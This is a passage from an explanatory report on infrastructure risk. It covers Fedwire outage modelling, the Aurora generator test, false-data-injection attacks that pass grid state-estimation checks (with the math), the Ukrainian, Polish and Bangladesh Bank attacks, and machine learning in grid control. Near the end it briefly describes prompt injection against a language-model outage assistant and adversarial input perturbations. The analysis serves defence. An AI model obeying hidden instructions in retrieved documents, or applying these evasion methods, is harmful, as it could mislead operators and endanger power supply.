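When TARGET2 stopped, payments stopped for all its participants. An outage at a single large bank can do more damage to other banks' liquidity, because they keep paying into that bank but receive nothing from it. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimates this effect for the United States. The paper is about cyberattacks, but the same calculation applies when a failed upgrade stops the bank.

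Their data are payments between banks in 2018 on Fedwire, the large-value payment system of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, together with each bank's reserves at the end of every day. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it. In the basic scenario, one of those five receives payments for a whole day but sends none. Every other bank makes the payments it made on that date in reality. The reserves of bank i at the end of the day are then

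R′_i = R_i − P_i

where R_i is its actual closing balance and P_i is what the stopped bank paid it that day. The researchers count bank i as impaired if R′_i falls far enough below its recent average. In an invented case, a bank usually closes with $10 billion and expects $4 billion of that from the stopped bank. It ends the day with $6 billion. If its threshold is $7 billion, it counts as impaired, although it has made no mistake and lost no money.

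On average, when one of the five banks stopped, only 6% of institutions crossed their threshold, but these included some very large banks. Weighted by assets and excluding the stopped bank, 38% of the network was impaired. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee's 2022 journal version lowers this to 31%, so about a third is a reasonable estimate.

An impaired bank in this model is short of reserves but has not failed. The basic scenario doesn't let it borrow from the Federal Reserve, as it could in practice, so the estimate is too pessimistic about how such a day would end. Other assumptions make the estimate more optimistic. The model excludes about half of Fedwire's participants, mostly small ones, from its count of impaired institutions, and it covers only one day. If the stoppage continues, the average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

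Other banks that fear a shortage might also hold back their own payments. Eisenbach and colleagues found that this makes matters worse, although it could in principle help by keeping money away from the stopped bank. The share of the network impaired rises by only about 1%, but the withheld payments can exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output. The three researchers later argued in *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025) that most work had treated cyber incidents and the state of financial markets as independent of each other. If a bank stopped paying during a market panic, its counterparties would have less money to spare and be more inclined to hoard it.

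The model also covers an outage that begins at a supplier. If a service provider shared by several large and medium-sized banks fails and those banks cannot send payments, banks holding an average of 60% of all assets become impaired. The failure of a shared supplier of fraud scores could have the same effect if its clients could not release payments without the scores.

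## Attacks on grid controls and bank transfers, 2007 to 2025

Between 2007 and 2025, researchers and intruders deliberately caused failures much like the accidental ones of 2003 to 2020. They sent equipment and banks commands that looked genuine, or fed false measurements to programs that relied on those measurements. None of the physical or financial losses depended on a learned model. A language model probably wrote one data-wiping script in the Polish attack of December 2025, but the attackers used that script against a manufacturer, not an energy site.

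### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, wrecked a diesel generator by operating the circuit breaker that connected it to the grid. CNN revealed the experiment, called Aurora, that September with a video of the generator shaking and smoking. According to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, the engineers opened the breaker and then closed it while the generator was out of step with the grid, repeating this until the mechanical stress damaged the machine.

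When a generator's breaker opens, its engine has no load to push against and speeds up, so the generator's voltage wave moves ahead of the grid's. The voltage across the open breaker is then

ΔV = 2V · sin(δ/2)

where V is the normal voltage and δ is the angle between the two waves. At 0° there is no difference and the breaker can close safely. At 60° the difference equals the full normal voltage, and at 180° it is twice that. Closing the breaker at a large angle sends a surge of current through the generator and wrenches its rotor back into step. The grid is so much heavier than one machine that the machine's shaft takes almost all of the shock.

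According to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*, a 5,000-horsepower engine drove the generator, whose manufacturer had reduced its rating from 3.8 to 2.8 megavolt-amperes for heavy duty. The coupling between the engine and the generator broke when the engine seized, producing the smoke in the video. The laboratory scrapped the whole unit.

The Aurora test showed that switching alone can destroy a machine, without explosives or a fault in the machine. According to Power Magazine, relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and did not disable protection such as synchronism-check relays, which are meant to stop a breaker closing out of step. The test is much weaker evidence about large power stations, because the laboratory tested only one small unit. CNN's sources claimed that the same attack would work on huge generators. SEL, which makes protection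 relays, thought the CNN report sensationalised the risk and questioned whether the demonstration was valid.

The test also did not show that an intruder could reach such a breaker over the internet. Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) disputes the popular account that thirty lines of code blew up a generator, and describes Aurora as a gap in relay protection that any competent protection engineer could exploit. A relay that reliably blocks out-of-step connections therefore protects the generator from an intruder, a careless technician or a faulty AI agent, while antivirus software helps only against malware.

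### False measurements that pass the check

An attacker can also mislead the people and programs that control the equipment, without attacking the equipment itself. State estimation normally exposes a broken meter because the meter's reading disagrees with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that false readings can pass this check if the attacker chooses them to fit the network.

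They used the simplified linear model of a grid, known as the DC power flow model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m measurements, x is the list of n unknown state variables (mostly voltage angles), and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has one row for each meter and one column for each unknown. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre's best estimate of x is

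x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to accurate meters. The program then calculates what each meter should have read if x̂ were right. The difference between the actual and calculated readings, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its overall size ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the program concludes that some measurements are bad. Engineers set τ so that ordinary meter errors rarely cross it. When the errors follow a normal distribution and each is scaled by its meter's usual error, the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, from which engineers can read the threshold for any chosen rate of false alarms.

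Suppose an attacker adds a false vector a = Hc to the measurements, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimated state. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c. The new residual is therefore

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two added terms cancel, so the residual does not change. If the original measurements passed the test, the false ones will too, however large c is.

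A simplified example shows why. Three equally accurate meters measure the same flow, which is the only unknown, and read 100, 101 and 99 MW. The estimate is their average, 100, and the residuals are 0, 1 and −1. If an attacker raises only the first reading by 30, the estimate becomes 110 and the residuals become 20, −9 and −11, which the program would flag. If the attacker raises all three by 30, the estimate becomes 130, but the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1.

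In a real grid, each state variable directly affects only the meters near it, so an attacker does not have to change every meter. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids of 9 to 300 substations. In the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, changing 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

The proof assumes an attacker with unusual knowledge and access, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe in the longer journal version of the paper. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and which normally only control centres hold. The attacker must also alter meters, many of them inside guarded substations, or change their data on the way to the control centre. Experienced operators might still notice that something was wrong. The linear model also becomes less accurate on large grids,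 so an attack designed with it may have limited effect there. But the 2011 paper shows that an attacker who cannot meet the exact condition may still hide smaller errors within the mismatch that the test tolerates.

Defenders have worked on both requirements. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews one approach, which is to protect a chosen set of meters so that nobody can alter them. In the toy case one protected meter is enough. If it still reads 100 while the other two read 131 and 129, the estimate is 120 and the residuals are −20, 11 and 9. To rule out every perfect attack in the linear model, the protected meters must determine the whole state on their own, which takes at least one meter for each unknown. In the 300-substation test grid that would be about 300 of the 1,122 meters. The paper also reports that in the more realistic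 nonlinear model, attacks are more likely to stay hidden if the attacker has an accurate model of the grid.

Defenders can also make the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) describes using devices on transmission lines to change the lines' electrical properties slightly, so that the control centre works with a new matrix H′. A false vector built from the old H then generally leaves a residual. A third response is better detection. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Grid*, cite a survey of detectors, some based on a model of the grid and others on data. A learned detector may spot false readings that agree with each other but don't match the time of day, although attackers can also craft inputs to mislead it.

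No publicly documented blackout has come from an attack of this kind. Agreement among measurements is evidence against random error but not against deliberate tampering. This is equally true when a program uses the measurements to forecast or recommend actions.

### Ukraine's outages of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers logged in to the control-room software of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine and opened the breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. These were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and the security training organisation SANS.

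American investigators interviewed staff at six organisations in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the account of those interviews published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that several people operated the breakers remotely, using the companies' own remote-access tools. The companies believed the intruders had obtained genuine login details beforehand. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence, but the interviews and documents supported one another. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

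Malware helped the intruders get in and slowed the recovery, but the intruders opened the breakers themselves. Many accounts blame the outage on BlackEnergy, malware that all three companies found on their computers. E-ISAC and SANS disagree, because neither BlackEnergy nor the disk-erasing program the attackers also used could have caused it. The control-room software worked as designed, but it could not distinguish an intruder with a valid login from an employee. It would also be unable to detect that an intruder had taken control of an AI agent with permission to operate breakers.

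The attackers also tried to delay the recovery. They erased computers, scheduled some of the companies' backup power supplies to switch off, and corrupted the devices that pass commands to equipment in substations. With those devices corrupted, operators could not have closed the breakers they controlled remotely, even from working computers. At least one company received thousands of bogus calls, which kept customers from getting through.

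Workers restored power by going to the substations and operating equipment by hand, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, reported that its substations were disconnected for three hours. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) gives six hours for Prykarpattyaoblenergo in western Ukraine, and course notes from LMU (2026) give a range of one to six. The figures for individual companies are less reliable than the total. Insurance Journal attributes about 80,000 affected customers to Prykarpattyaoblenergo, while E-ISAC and SANS take the same number from a Kyivoblenergo announcement. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 disconnected substations across all three companies but acknowledge that this is probably too low, and Kyivoblenergo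 alone listed 30.

E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached only a very small share of the country's consumers. The attackers struck distribution networks, which deliver power locally rather than carrying it between regions, so the outages did not spread as the 2003 blackout had from Ohio. Opening the breakers also did not damage the lines and transformers behind them, so power returned once workers closed them again. The damage to the control equipment lasted longer, and the companies were still operating under constraints when the American account came out two months later.

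A second attack, on 17 December 2016, struck a transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for about an hour, and staff again restored it by switching to manual control. Public accounts do not give a reliable count of the customers affected. The malware, which security companies named Industroyer and CrashOverride, could send commands to breakers itself. It used ordinary programmed instructions, not machine learning, but it automated some of the work that attackers had done by hand a year earlier. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used* (2017) examined it for lessons that other grid companies could use. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, so that equipment would be exposed when staff reconnected it, but had failed because of errors in their own code. If Dragos is right, the length of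 the outage is a poor guide to what the attackers intended.

### Poland's wind, solar and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers disabled equipment at Polish wind and solar farms and broke into two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, published its first findings a month later. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because the attackers asked for no ransom and sought only to destroy.

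| Target | What the attackers did | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled the controllers and communication devices that link them to grid operators, and some computers and relays | Operators lost contact; generation continued |
| Large heat plant, nearly 500,000 customers | Began to overwrite data on more than 100 computers before security software stopped them; damaged some server disks | No interruption reported |
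| Smaller heat plant, 50,000 residents | Stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system | Short stoppage in the plant; no customer lost heat or electricity |

The attackers reached the wind and solar farms through internet-facing security devices that did not require a second proof of identity. Many of the controllers behind them still had the manufacturer's default password. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted files from others. At two sites they also shut down protection relays, which left equipment more exposed to damage from a short circuit. The farms kept generating because they did not need instructions from the grid operator. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that the Polish grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped.

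The large heat plant kept its data mainly because its security software had placed decoy files on the computers and raised an alarm when a program began to change them. CERT Polska traced suspicious activity at the plant back to March 2025, long before the alarm, but could not fully confirm that the same attackers were responsible throughout.

The attack on the smaller plant became known later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, found that the attackers had reached the plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote installations, and a wrong setting allowed any device on that network to contact any other. The attackers spent about a week exploring the plant's systems, and on 29 December they stopped its controllers and locked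 them with a new password.

At about 7:30 a.m., staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The reset got the plant running but erased the controllers' logs, so investigators spent more than three months reconstructing the attack from other records. The plant had at first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day. If the plant had been the only target, the stoppage might well have been recorded as a contractor's mistake. Other attacks may be missing from the public record for the same reason.

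CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the August analysis, describes the attack as the first on Poland's energy sector intended purely to destroy. It warns that the faulty network setting was common in Poland and is probably widespread abroad. CERT Polska recommends that plants treat such private networks as untrusted and restrict communication between devices on them.

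Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers largely matched those of Static Tundra, a group that The Hacker News (2026) links to Russia's Federal Security Service. According to the same article, the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to a different group. CERT Polska also found similarities to the tools of Sandworm, the Russian group that, according to the LMU notes, caused the 2015 outages in Ukraine, but considered them too general to show who was responsible.

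### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

On the night of 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computer network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, tried to move about $951 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent 35 payment instructions over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders. The instructions carried the central bank's valid credentials, so they looked genuine in New York. As in Ukraine, the receiving system accepted an intruder's instructions because it could check the login but not who was using it.

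The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, worth $101 million. A $20 million payment to Sri Lanka came back. The other $81 million, or 8.5% of the amount the thieves tried to steal, reached accounts at a bank in Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos. The Philippine authorities later recovered about $15 million. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft in 2018.

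According to press investigations, a sanctions filter held up most of the remaining $850 million by accident. The filter compares the words in payment messages with the names of sanctioned people and companies. The Manila bank's branch was on Jupiter Street, and a sanctioned shipping company also had Jupiter in its name. Staff reviewed the payments because of the match and then noticed how unusual the orders were. The filter had no rule for detecting forged instructions and might not have flagged the payments if the branch had been on another street.

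The Sri Lankan payment failed because staff at Deutsche Bank, which was passing it on, noticed that the thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name as "fandation" and asked about it. The Manila payments went to accounts in the names of private individuals, which was unusual for a central bank. A simple automatic rule, or a fraud model trained on the central bank's past payments, might have flagged them.

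Bangladesh Bank was slow to discover the theft. The thieves had tampered with its SWIFT software so that a printer stopped producing the usual record of transfers, and staff at first took this for a printer fault. Like FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, they had no separate warning that a silent machine meant something was wrong. The thieves also timed the theft around days off in three countries. Friday was part of the weekend in Bangladesh, New York was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. The bank's requests to stop the payments reached Manila, but most of the money still left the accounts on Tuesday. By then the New York Fed had already completed its part of the transfers, and recovering the money depended on a foreign bank, regulators and courts.

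### Skilled labour, site knowledge and manual control

E-ISAC and SANS concluded that the 2015 attackers' greatest strength was their ability to carry out long reconnaissance and coordinate closely, more than any of their tools. They had probably been inside the Ukrainian companies' networks for more than six months. The three companies used different control systems, so the attackers had to learn to operate each one, and they probably tested their corrupted device software on their own equipment beforehand. That work needs people who understand both computer intrusion and electricity distribution. AI tools might reduce how much of this labour an attack needs, but none of these cases is a test of that.

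In Poland, how much the attackers needed to know about a site depended on their goal. They could damage communications at 30 farms with largely the same, partly automated method because the sites used similar equipment and default passwords. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. Standard equipment and shared passwords thus let an attacker deliberately trigger a common-mode failure. Stopping a turbine, by contrast, took a week of exploration at one particular plant, and the attackers still failed to reach some of its motor drives because they looked for the control pages in the wrong place on the network.

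Manual control kept the outages short in Ukraine, and backups of the controller programs did the same at the Polish heat plant. Both depended on trained staff who could reach the equipment. Many newer sites have fewer people nearby, and the substations at Polish wind and solar farms are typically unmanned. A company that automates more of its switching and cuts the staff who could do it by hand would recover more slowly from the same attack, whether or not its automation used AI.

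A grid worker can restore power by driving out and closing a breaker, but Bangladesh Bank had no similar way to undo the transfers once they had gone through. The thieves needed detailed knowledge of the bank's software and of three countries' holidays. They lost $20 million because of a spelling mistake that a language model would now correct in seconds.

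## Machine learning in grid operation since 2016

Grid operators have used machine learning more for forecasting and planning than for control. A wrong forecast affects equipment only if the person or program using it fails to catch the error, whereas a wrong command from a controller changes the flow of power at once. Researchers have tested learned controllers mostly in simulation, so the results are better evidence of what such controllers might do than of what they do on a working grid.

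### What operators use it for

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, describes two of the forecasting tools in use there in its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead. Staff use the results to analyse problems in the electricity market, so an error may mislead them but does not itself disconnect any part of the grid.

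ERCOT is also developing a machine-learning tool to find errors in the market prices that its conventional dispatch software produces. Most price anomalies came from wrong data entering that software, and ERCOT's existing rule-based check could miss some of them for more than six months.

Utilities also use AI to decide what to inspect and repair. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists maintenance prioritisation and demand forecasting among AI's applications. ADMIE, the Greek transmission operator, has a fully operational digital maintenance centre, according to Flash.gr's *ΑΔΜΗΕ*. Drones, cameras and sensors inspect its lines and substations, and algorithms flag anomalies and rank the repairs. The New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Trees caused the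 first three line failures around Cleveland in 2003, so a model that finds an overgrown tree in time could prevent a blackout. The model could also do harm if a company relied on it to cut back other inspections and it missed an overgrown tree.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has tried language models in outage planning. It receives many requests to take lines and power stations out of service, and a wrong entry can mislead the studies that depend on it. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot of Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. CAISO wants Genie to detect anomalies in new requests, identify the routes they affect and recommend next steps, while operators keep the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that operators tested Genie's four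 agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and the District of Columbia, has been cautious about AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes from the company's experiments that AI has enormous potential but will take time to deliver it. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) reports on a summit where engineers were still exchanging ideas about how PJM might apply AI.

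Language models might one day advise operators in emergencies. In a review, ERCOT suggests that they could recommend load shedding, but warns that they have little specialised training data, lack safety guardrails and adapt poorly to physical principles. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes an attempt to address the last weakness. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services are evaluating assistants that combine learned models with explicit knowledge of grid physics. PNNL will test the assistants in its own control centre, and they could be used to decide where to shut off power during wildfires.

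The table orders the uses roughly by how directly a model's output would affect equipment.

| Use | What the output does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Informs staff | In use at ERCOT |
| Maintenance | Ranks inspections and repairs | In use at ADMIE |
| Outage planning | Checks requests and suggests next steps | Pilot at CAISO |
| Optimal dispatch | Would speed up a calculation that sets generation | Possible use at ERCOT |
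| Emergency switching advice | Would recommend actions to operators | Laboratory evaluation at PNNL |
| Voltage and frequency control | Would adjust equipment directly | Possible use in ERCOT's review; simulation elsewhere |

ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to models whose reasoning people cannot follow. It also reports that much of its data is incomplete or inconsistent, that few of its staff are prepared to build such models, and that security standards limit its use of cloud computing.

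### Optimal power flow and its learned shortcut

Grid operators regularly have to work out how much each power station should generate. The calculation is called optimal power flow. In a simplified form, it chooses the outputs P_g that minimise the total cost

Σ c_g P_g

subject to these limits:

- Σ P_g = D, so that generation equals demand;
- P_g^min ≤ P_g ≤ P_g^max for each power station g;
- |F_l| ≤ F_l^max for each line l.

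Here c_g is the cost of a megawatt-hour from station g, D is total demand, and F_l is the flow on line l determined by circuit laws. The full version also includes voltage, reactive power and losses, which make the equations nonlinear and much harder to solve.

The N-1 rule adds many more limits. For every line k that might fail, the flow on each remaining line must also stay within its rating:

|F_l^(k)| ≤ F_l^max

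A grid of 1,000 lines has almost a million such combinations. ERCOT says its version of this calculation takes so much computing time that ERCOT has to limit the scope of its real-time studies, and that machine learning may help. Engineers can first solve thousands of cases with conventional software, then train a neural network to predict the solution from the pattern of demand. The trained network needs only a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so it can produce a prediction in a fraction of a second.

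Similar shortcuts may speed up studies of future grid connections. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory claims that such studies can run up to a thousand times faster (POWER Magazine, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). His team trains its models on voltages, power and frequency under a wide range of conditions. Hamann also said that operators examine only a handful of the billions of plausible scenarios. According to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. Planning is a relatively safe place to start because engineers can repeat a doubtful study with slower software before anything connects to the grid.

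Live dispatch leaves less time to check a neural network's output, and a low average error can hide rare, large errors. Suppose engineers test a network on 10,000 cases. Its estimate of a line's power flow is off by 0.4 MW in 9,990 of them and by 100 MW in the other ten, so the average error is only about 0.5 MW. If those ten cases all involve severe cold and a power station out of service, the large errors occur when the grid has the least margin.

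### Two lines and a missing rule

A model can also give a cheap answer that appears safe but breaks the N-1 rule. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect a distant power station to a town that consumes 150 MW. Power costs £30 per megawatt-hour from the station and £80 from a generator inside the town. A program that minimises cost subject only to the ordinary line limits will take all 150 MW from the station, at a cost of £4,500 an hour. Each line will then carry 75 MW, well within its rating.

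If one line then trips, the other carries all 150 MW, or 150% of its rating. Zhou, Li and Lu (2026), in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, use a simple simulator that removes the failed lines, recalculates the flows, and fails any line above its capacity, repeating until no more lines fail. In this example, it would remove the second line in the next round and cut the town off from the distant station. A real line can usually carry an overload for a short time, but the operator might have only minutes to reduce one as large as 50%.

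Under the N-1 rule, the two lines together may carry at most 100 MW. The town's own generator has to supply the other 50 MW, which raises the cost from £4,500 to £7,000 an hour. The extra cost pays for protection against a failure that may not happen that day. A model that learned the cost but not the N-1 rule would choose the £4,500 solution. If its developers scored it only on cost and present overloads, it would appear to save 36%.

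Training the model on solutions that satisfy the rule fixes most of this problem. However, the cheapest secure solution is at the limit of 100 MW, because every megawatt below it costs an extra £50 an hour. If the model's errors are equally likely to be high or low, about half of its answers will exceed the limit. Engineers can train it against a limit of 95 MW, which adds £250 an hour to the cost and leaves a margin of 5 MW. That margin is enough only if the model's largest error is below 5 MW, which tests on a sample of cases cannot establish.

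For some neural networks, engineers can calculate the largest possible error. In a common type, each unit computes a weighted sum a and returns y = max(0, a). If a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, these inequalities describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ U·b, y ≤ a − L(1 − b)

where b is either 0 or 1. Setting b to 1 forces y to equal a, and setting it to 0 forces y to equal 0. With every unit written in this way, optimisation software can search for the demand pattern that causes the worst overload. If the search finishes, it proves that no other pattern in the chosen range does worse.

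The proof may take too long for a large network, because each unit adds a yes-or-no choice that can double the number of combinations to check. It also covers only the range of demand that the engineers specified. A proof that the error stays below 4 MW while the town consumes between 100 and 200 MW gives no assurance at 210 MW. The proof also does not help if the mathematical description of the grid is wrong. In 2003, for example, the Midwest operator's map still showed a failed line in service. A conventional program can also check each learned answer before anyone uses it, although this gives up some of the time saved.

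Zhou and colleagues use machine learning for a more modest task, ranking lines by their exposure to cascading failures. Simulating every combination of failures is impractical because a grid of 1,000 lines has about 166 million combinations of three. They train their model on simulated cascades from a few grids, then use it to rank the lines of a grid it was not trained on. It identified more of the vulnerable lines than two standard measures of a line's importance did at every cut-off they tested. The cascades came from simplified power-flow equations, so the result still needs confirmation on real outages. An error in the ranking wastes some computing time if operators use it to add cases to their usual list, but may leave a dangerous line unchecked if they use it to drop cases.

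### A controller trained on a simplified British grid

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. Most training has to happen in simulation, because early attempts are often bad and a working grid cannot withstand thousands of them.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, trained an AI controller to steady a simplified model of the UK grid after the loss of a line. The controller changes how easily current flows through the remaining lines (their admittance). Series capacitors with electronic switches can do this on real lines.

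The simulation follows an equation for each bus, a point where lines meet generators or customers:

m_i θ̈_i + γ_i θ̇_i = P_i + Σ K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

The angle θ_i is how far the voltage at bus i is ahead of or behind a steady 50 Hz wave, so its rate of change, θ̇_i, measures how far the local frequency is from 50 Hz. The bus has inertia m_i and damping γ_i, and P_i is the power it generates (positive) or consumes (negative). K_ij is the strength of its connection to bus j, which rises with the line's admittance and drops to zero when the line fails.

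In each round of training, the simulator removes one line and gives the controller the state of the grid, including which line has failed. The controller may adjust the other lines once. Its reward is

R = ΔΞ / (1 + 0.05·n)

where ΔΞ is the reduction in frequency fluctuations and n is the number of lines it adjusts. Changing 20 lines halves the reward, so the controller learns to use few of them. A separate small reward discourages it from acting when action has no effect.

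The simplified grid has 54 buses and 114 lines. Nine of the lines would split the grid if they failed, so Park and colleagues tested the controller on failures of the other 105. It reduced fluctuations in the ten seconds after a failure by about 53% on average. The most severe fault caused about ten million times as much fluctuation as the mildest, and most of the controller's improvement came on the severe faults. It slightly increased the fluctuations after one mild fault. A version that could adjust only five well-chosen lines performed about as well as one that could adjust all 114. At the $20 million per installation that the paper cites, five devices would cost $100 million, compared with about $2.3 billion for 114.

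The 53% reduction is in Ξ, which Park and colleagues define as the variance of frequency between buses, weighted by inertia and averaged over time. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical deviation falls by about 31% (the square root of 0.47 is 0.69). This is still useful, but smaller than a reader might expect from the headline figure.

Ξ also leaves out the fall in frequency that triggers load shedding, because it measures how much the buses differ from one another after subtracting the grid-wide average. If a large power station failed and every remaining generator slowed at the same rate, Ξ would stay at zero while frequency fell towards 49 Hz. Park and colleagues cite the British blackout of 2019 and the Texas crisis of 2021 as reasons for their work. Lost generation contributed heavily to both, but their tests remove only lines.

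The simulation assumes a constant voltage at every bus, so it cannot reproduce a voltage collapse or the voltage increases that preceded the Iberian blackout. Its equation also omits protection relays, which spread the 2003 cascade by disconnecting line after line. The controller receives immediate, accurate information about which line has failed. FirstEnergy's operators didn't have that information in 2003, and a false report could lead the controller to adjust the wrong lines.

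Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the method works on a full-size grid, with several simultaneous faults, or with existing dispatch systems. They trained the controller on the same 105 faults they used to evaluate it, so the 53% figure does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar fault. The lines involved can fail in 5,460 different pairs, and a cascade quickly involves more than two lines. The experiment shows that a learned controller can find good adjustments in a small model, but the method is still far from ready for use in a control room.

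### Weather outside the training data

When extreme weather differs from the data a demand forecasting model was trained on, the size of the forecast error depends partly on the type of model. ERCOT's forecasting tools average the results of seven types, six of which normally consist of decision trees. A decision tree sorts past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a typical value for each group, so its prediction stops changing once conditions are more extreme than any in its records.

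Suppose a tree-based model was trained on records that go down to −5°C, when demand was 60 GW. At −12°C it still predicts roughly 60 GW. If electric heaters push demand to 72 GW, the operator will have scheduled 12 GW too little. A straight-line model would predict a rise, but would probably underestimate it if many heat pumps switch to less efficient backup heaters in severe cold.

Averaging several models helps only when their errors differ. If seven models are each typically wrong by 300 MW and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 113 MW. If all seven were trained on data from the same mild winters, they may be wrong in the same direction, and the average can be wrong by the full 300 MW. Their agreement would then give a dispatcher false confidence, much as matching false measurements did in state estimation.

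ERCOT adds a forecast from another type of neural network during some extreme weather. It also suggests a model that would warn operators when the weather makes large forecast errors likely, so that they could arrange more reserves. This is a sensible use, since operators can know a forecast is unreliable without having an accurate one. But the warning model would have to learn from the same few extreme days as the forecasting models.

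New batteries, solar farms and data centres change the relationship between weather and demand, and ERCOT says that power system models need continual tuning for this reason. A forecasting model can therefore become less accurate even when its code has no faults and the weather is normal.

### Small false inputs and hidden instructions

An attacker can exploit a learned model by making many small changes that add up. In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for a task force of the engineering society IEEE, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter to such attacks on power systems. They compare how one well-known method affects image recognition with how it affects programs that detect false grid measurements. Attackers can thus target the programs that operators might use to catch manipulated data.

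Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large forecast error. Suppose a simple demand forecaster uses 40 weather stations and adds 20 MW to predicted demand for each degree that any station gets colder. If each station has a random error of about half a degree, most of the errors cancel out and the forecast is typically wrong by about 63 MW. If an attacker makes every station read half a degree too warm, the forecast is 400 MW too low, even though no single reading looks suspicious. Neural networks can be more sensitive than this, because the attacker can choose the direction of each change to suit that day's inputs.

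False weather readings come from outside the guarded control network and, unlike the false measurements that Liu and colleagues described, do not have to fit the laws of circuits. ERCOT makes the related point that data nobody considered sensitive may need stronger protection once an operator uses it for critical decisions. An attacker would still need access to the data and some knowledge of the model, and staff could catch false readings by comparing them with an independent weather service.

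Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as information. A system such as CAISO's Genie reads maintenance requests, past records and operating procedures. If someone tampered with one of those documents, the assistant might leave out a conflict between two planned outages or recommend the wrong procedure. Genie is designed to retrieve source documents to reduce invented answers, but retrieval offers little protection if those documents contain false instructions.

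The damage depends on what the assistant can do. Because Genie only makes suggestions, an operator would have to accept a bad one before it affected the grid, as in the scenario Thapa and colleagues describe. An agent with permission to approve outages or operate breakers could affect the grid without an operator making that mistake.

### Controllers that react to one another

Several controllers that work well alone may fail together. Suppose that the grid has an imbalance x_t, and each of N controllers tries to correct a share a of it. After they have all acted, the imbalance is

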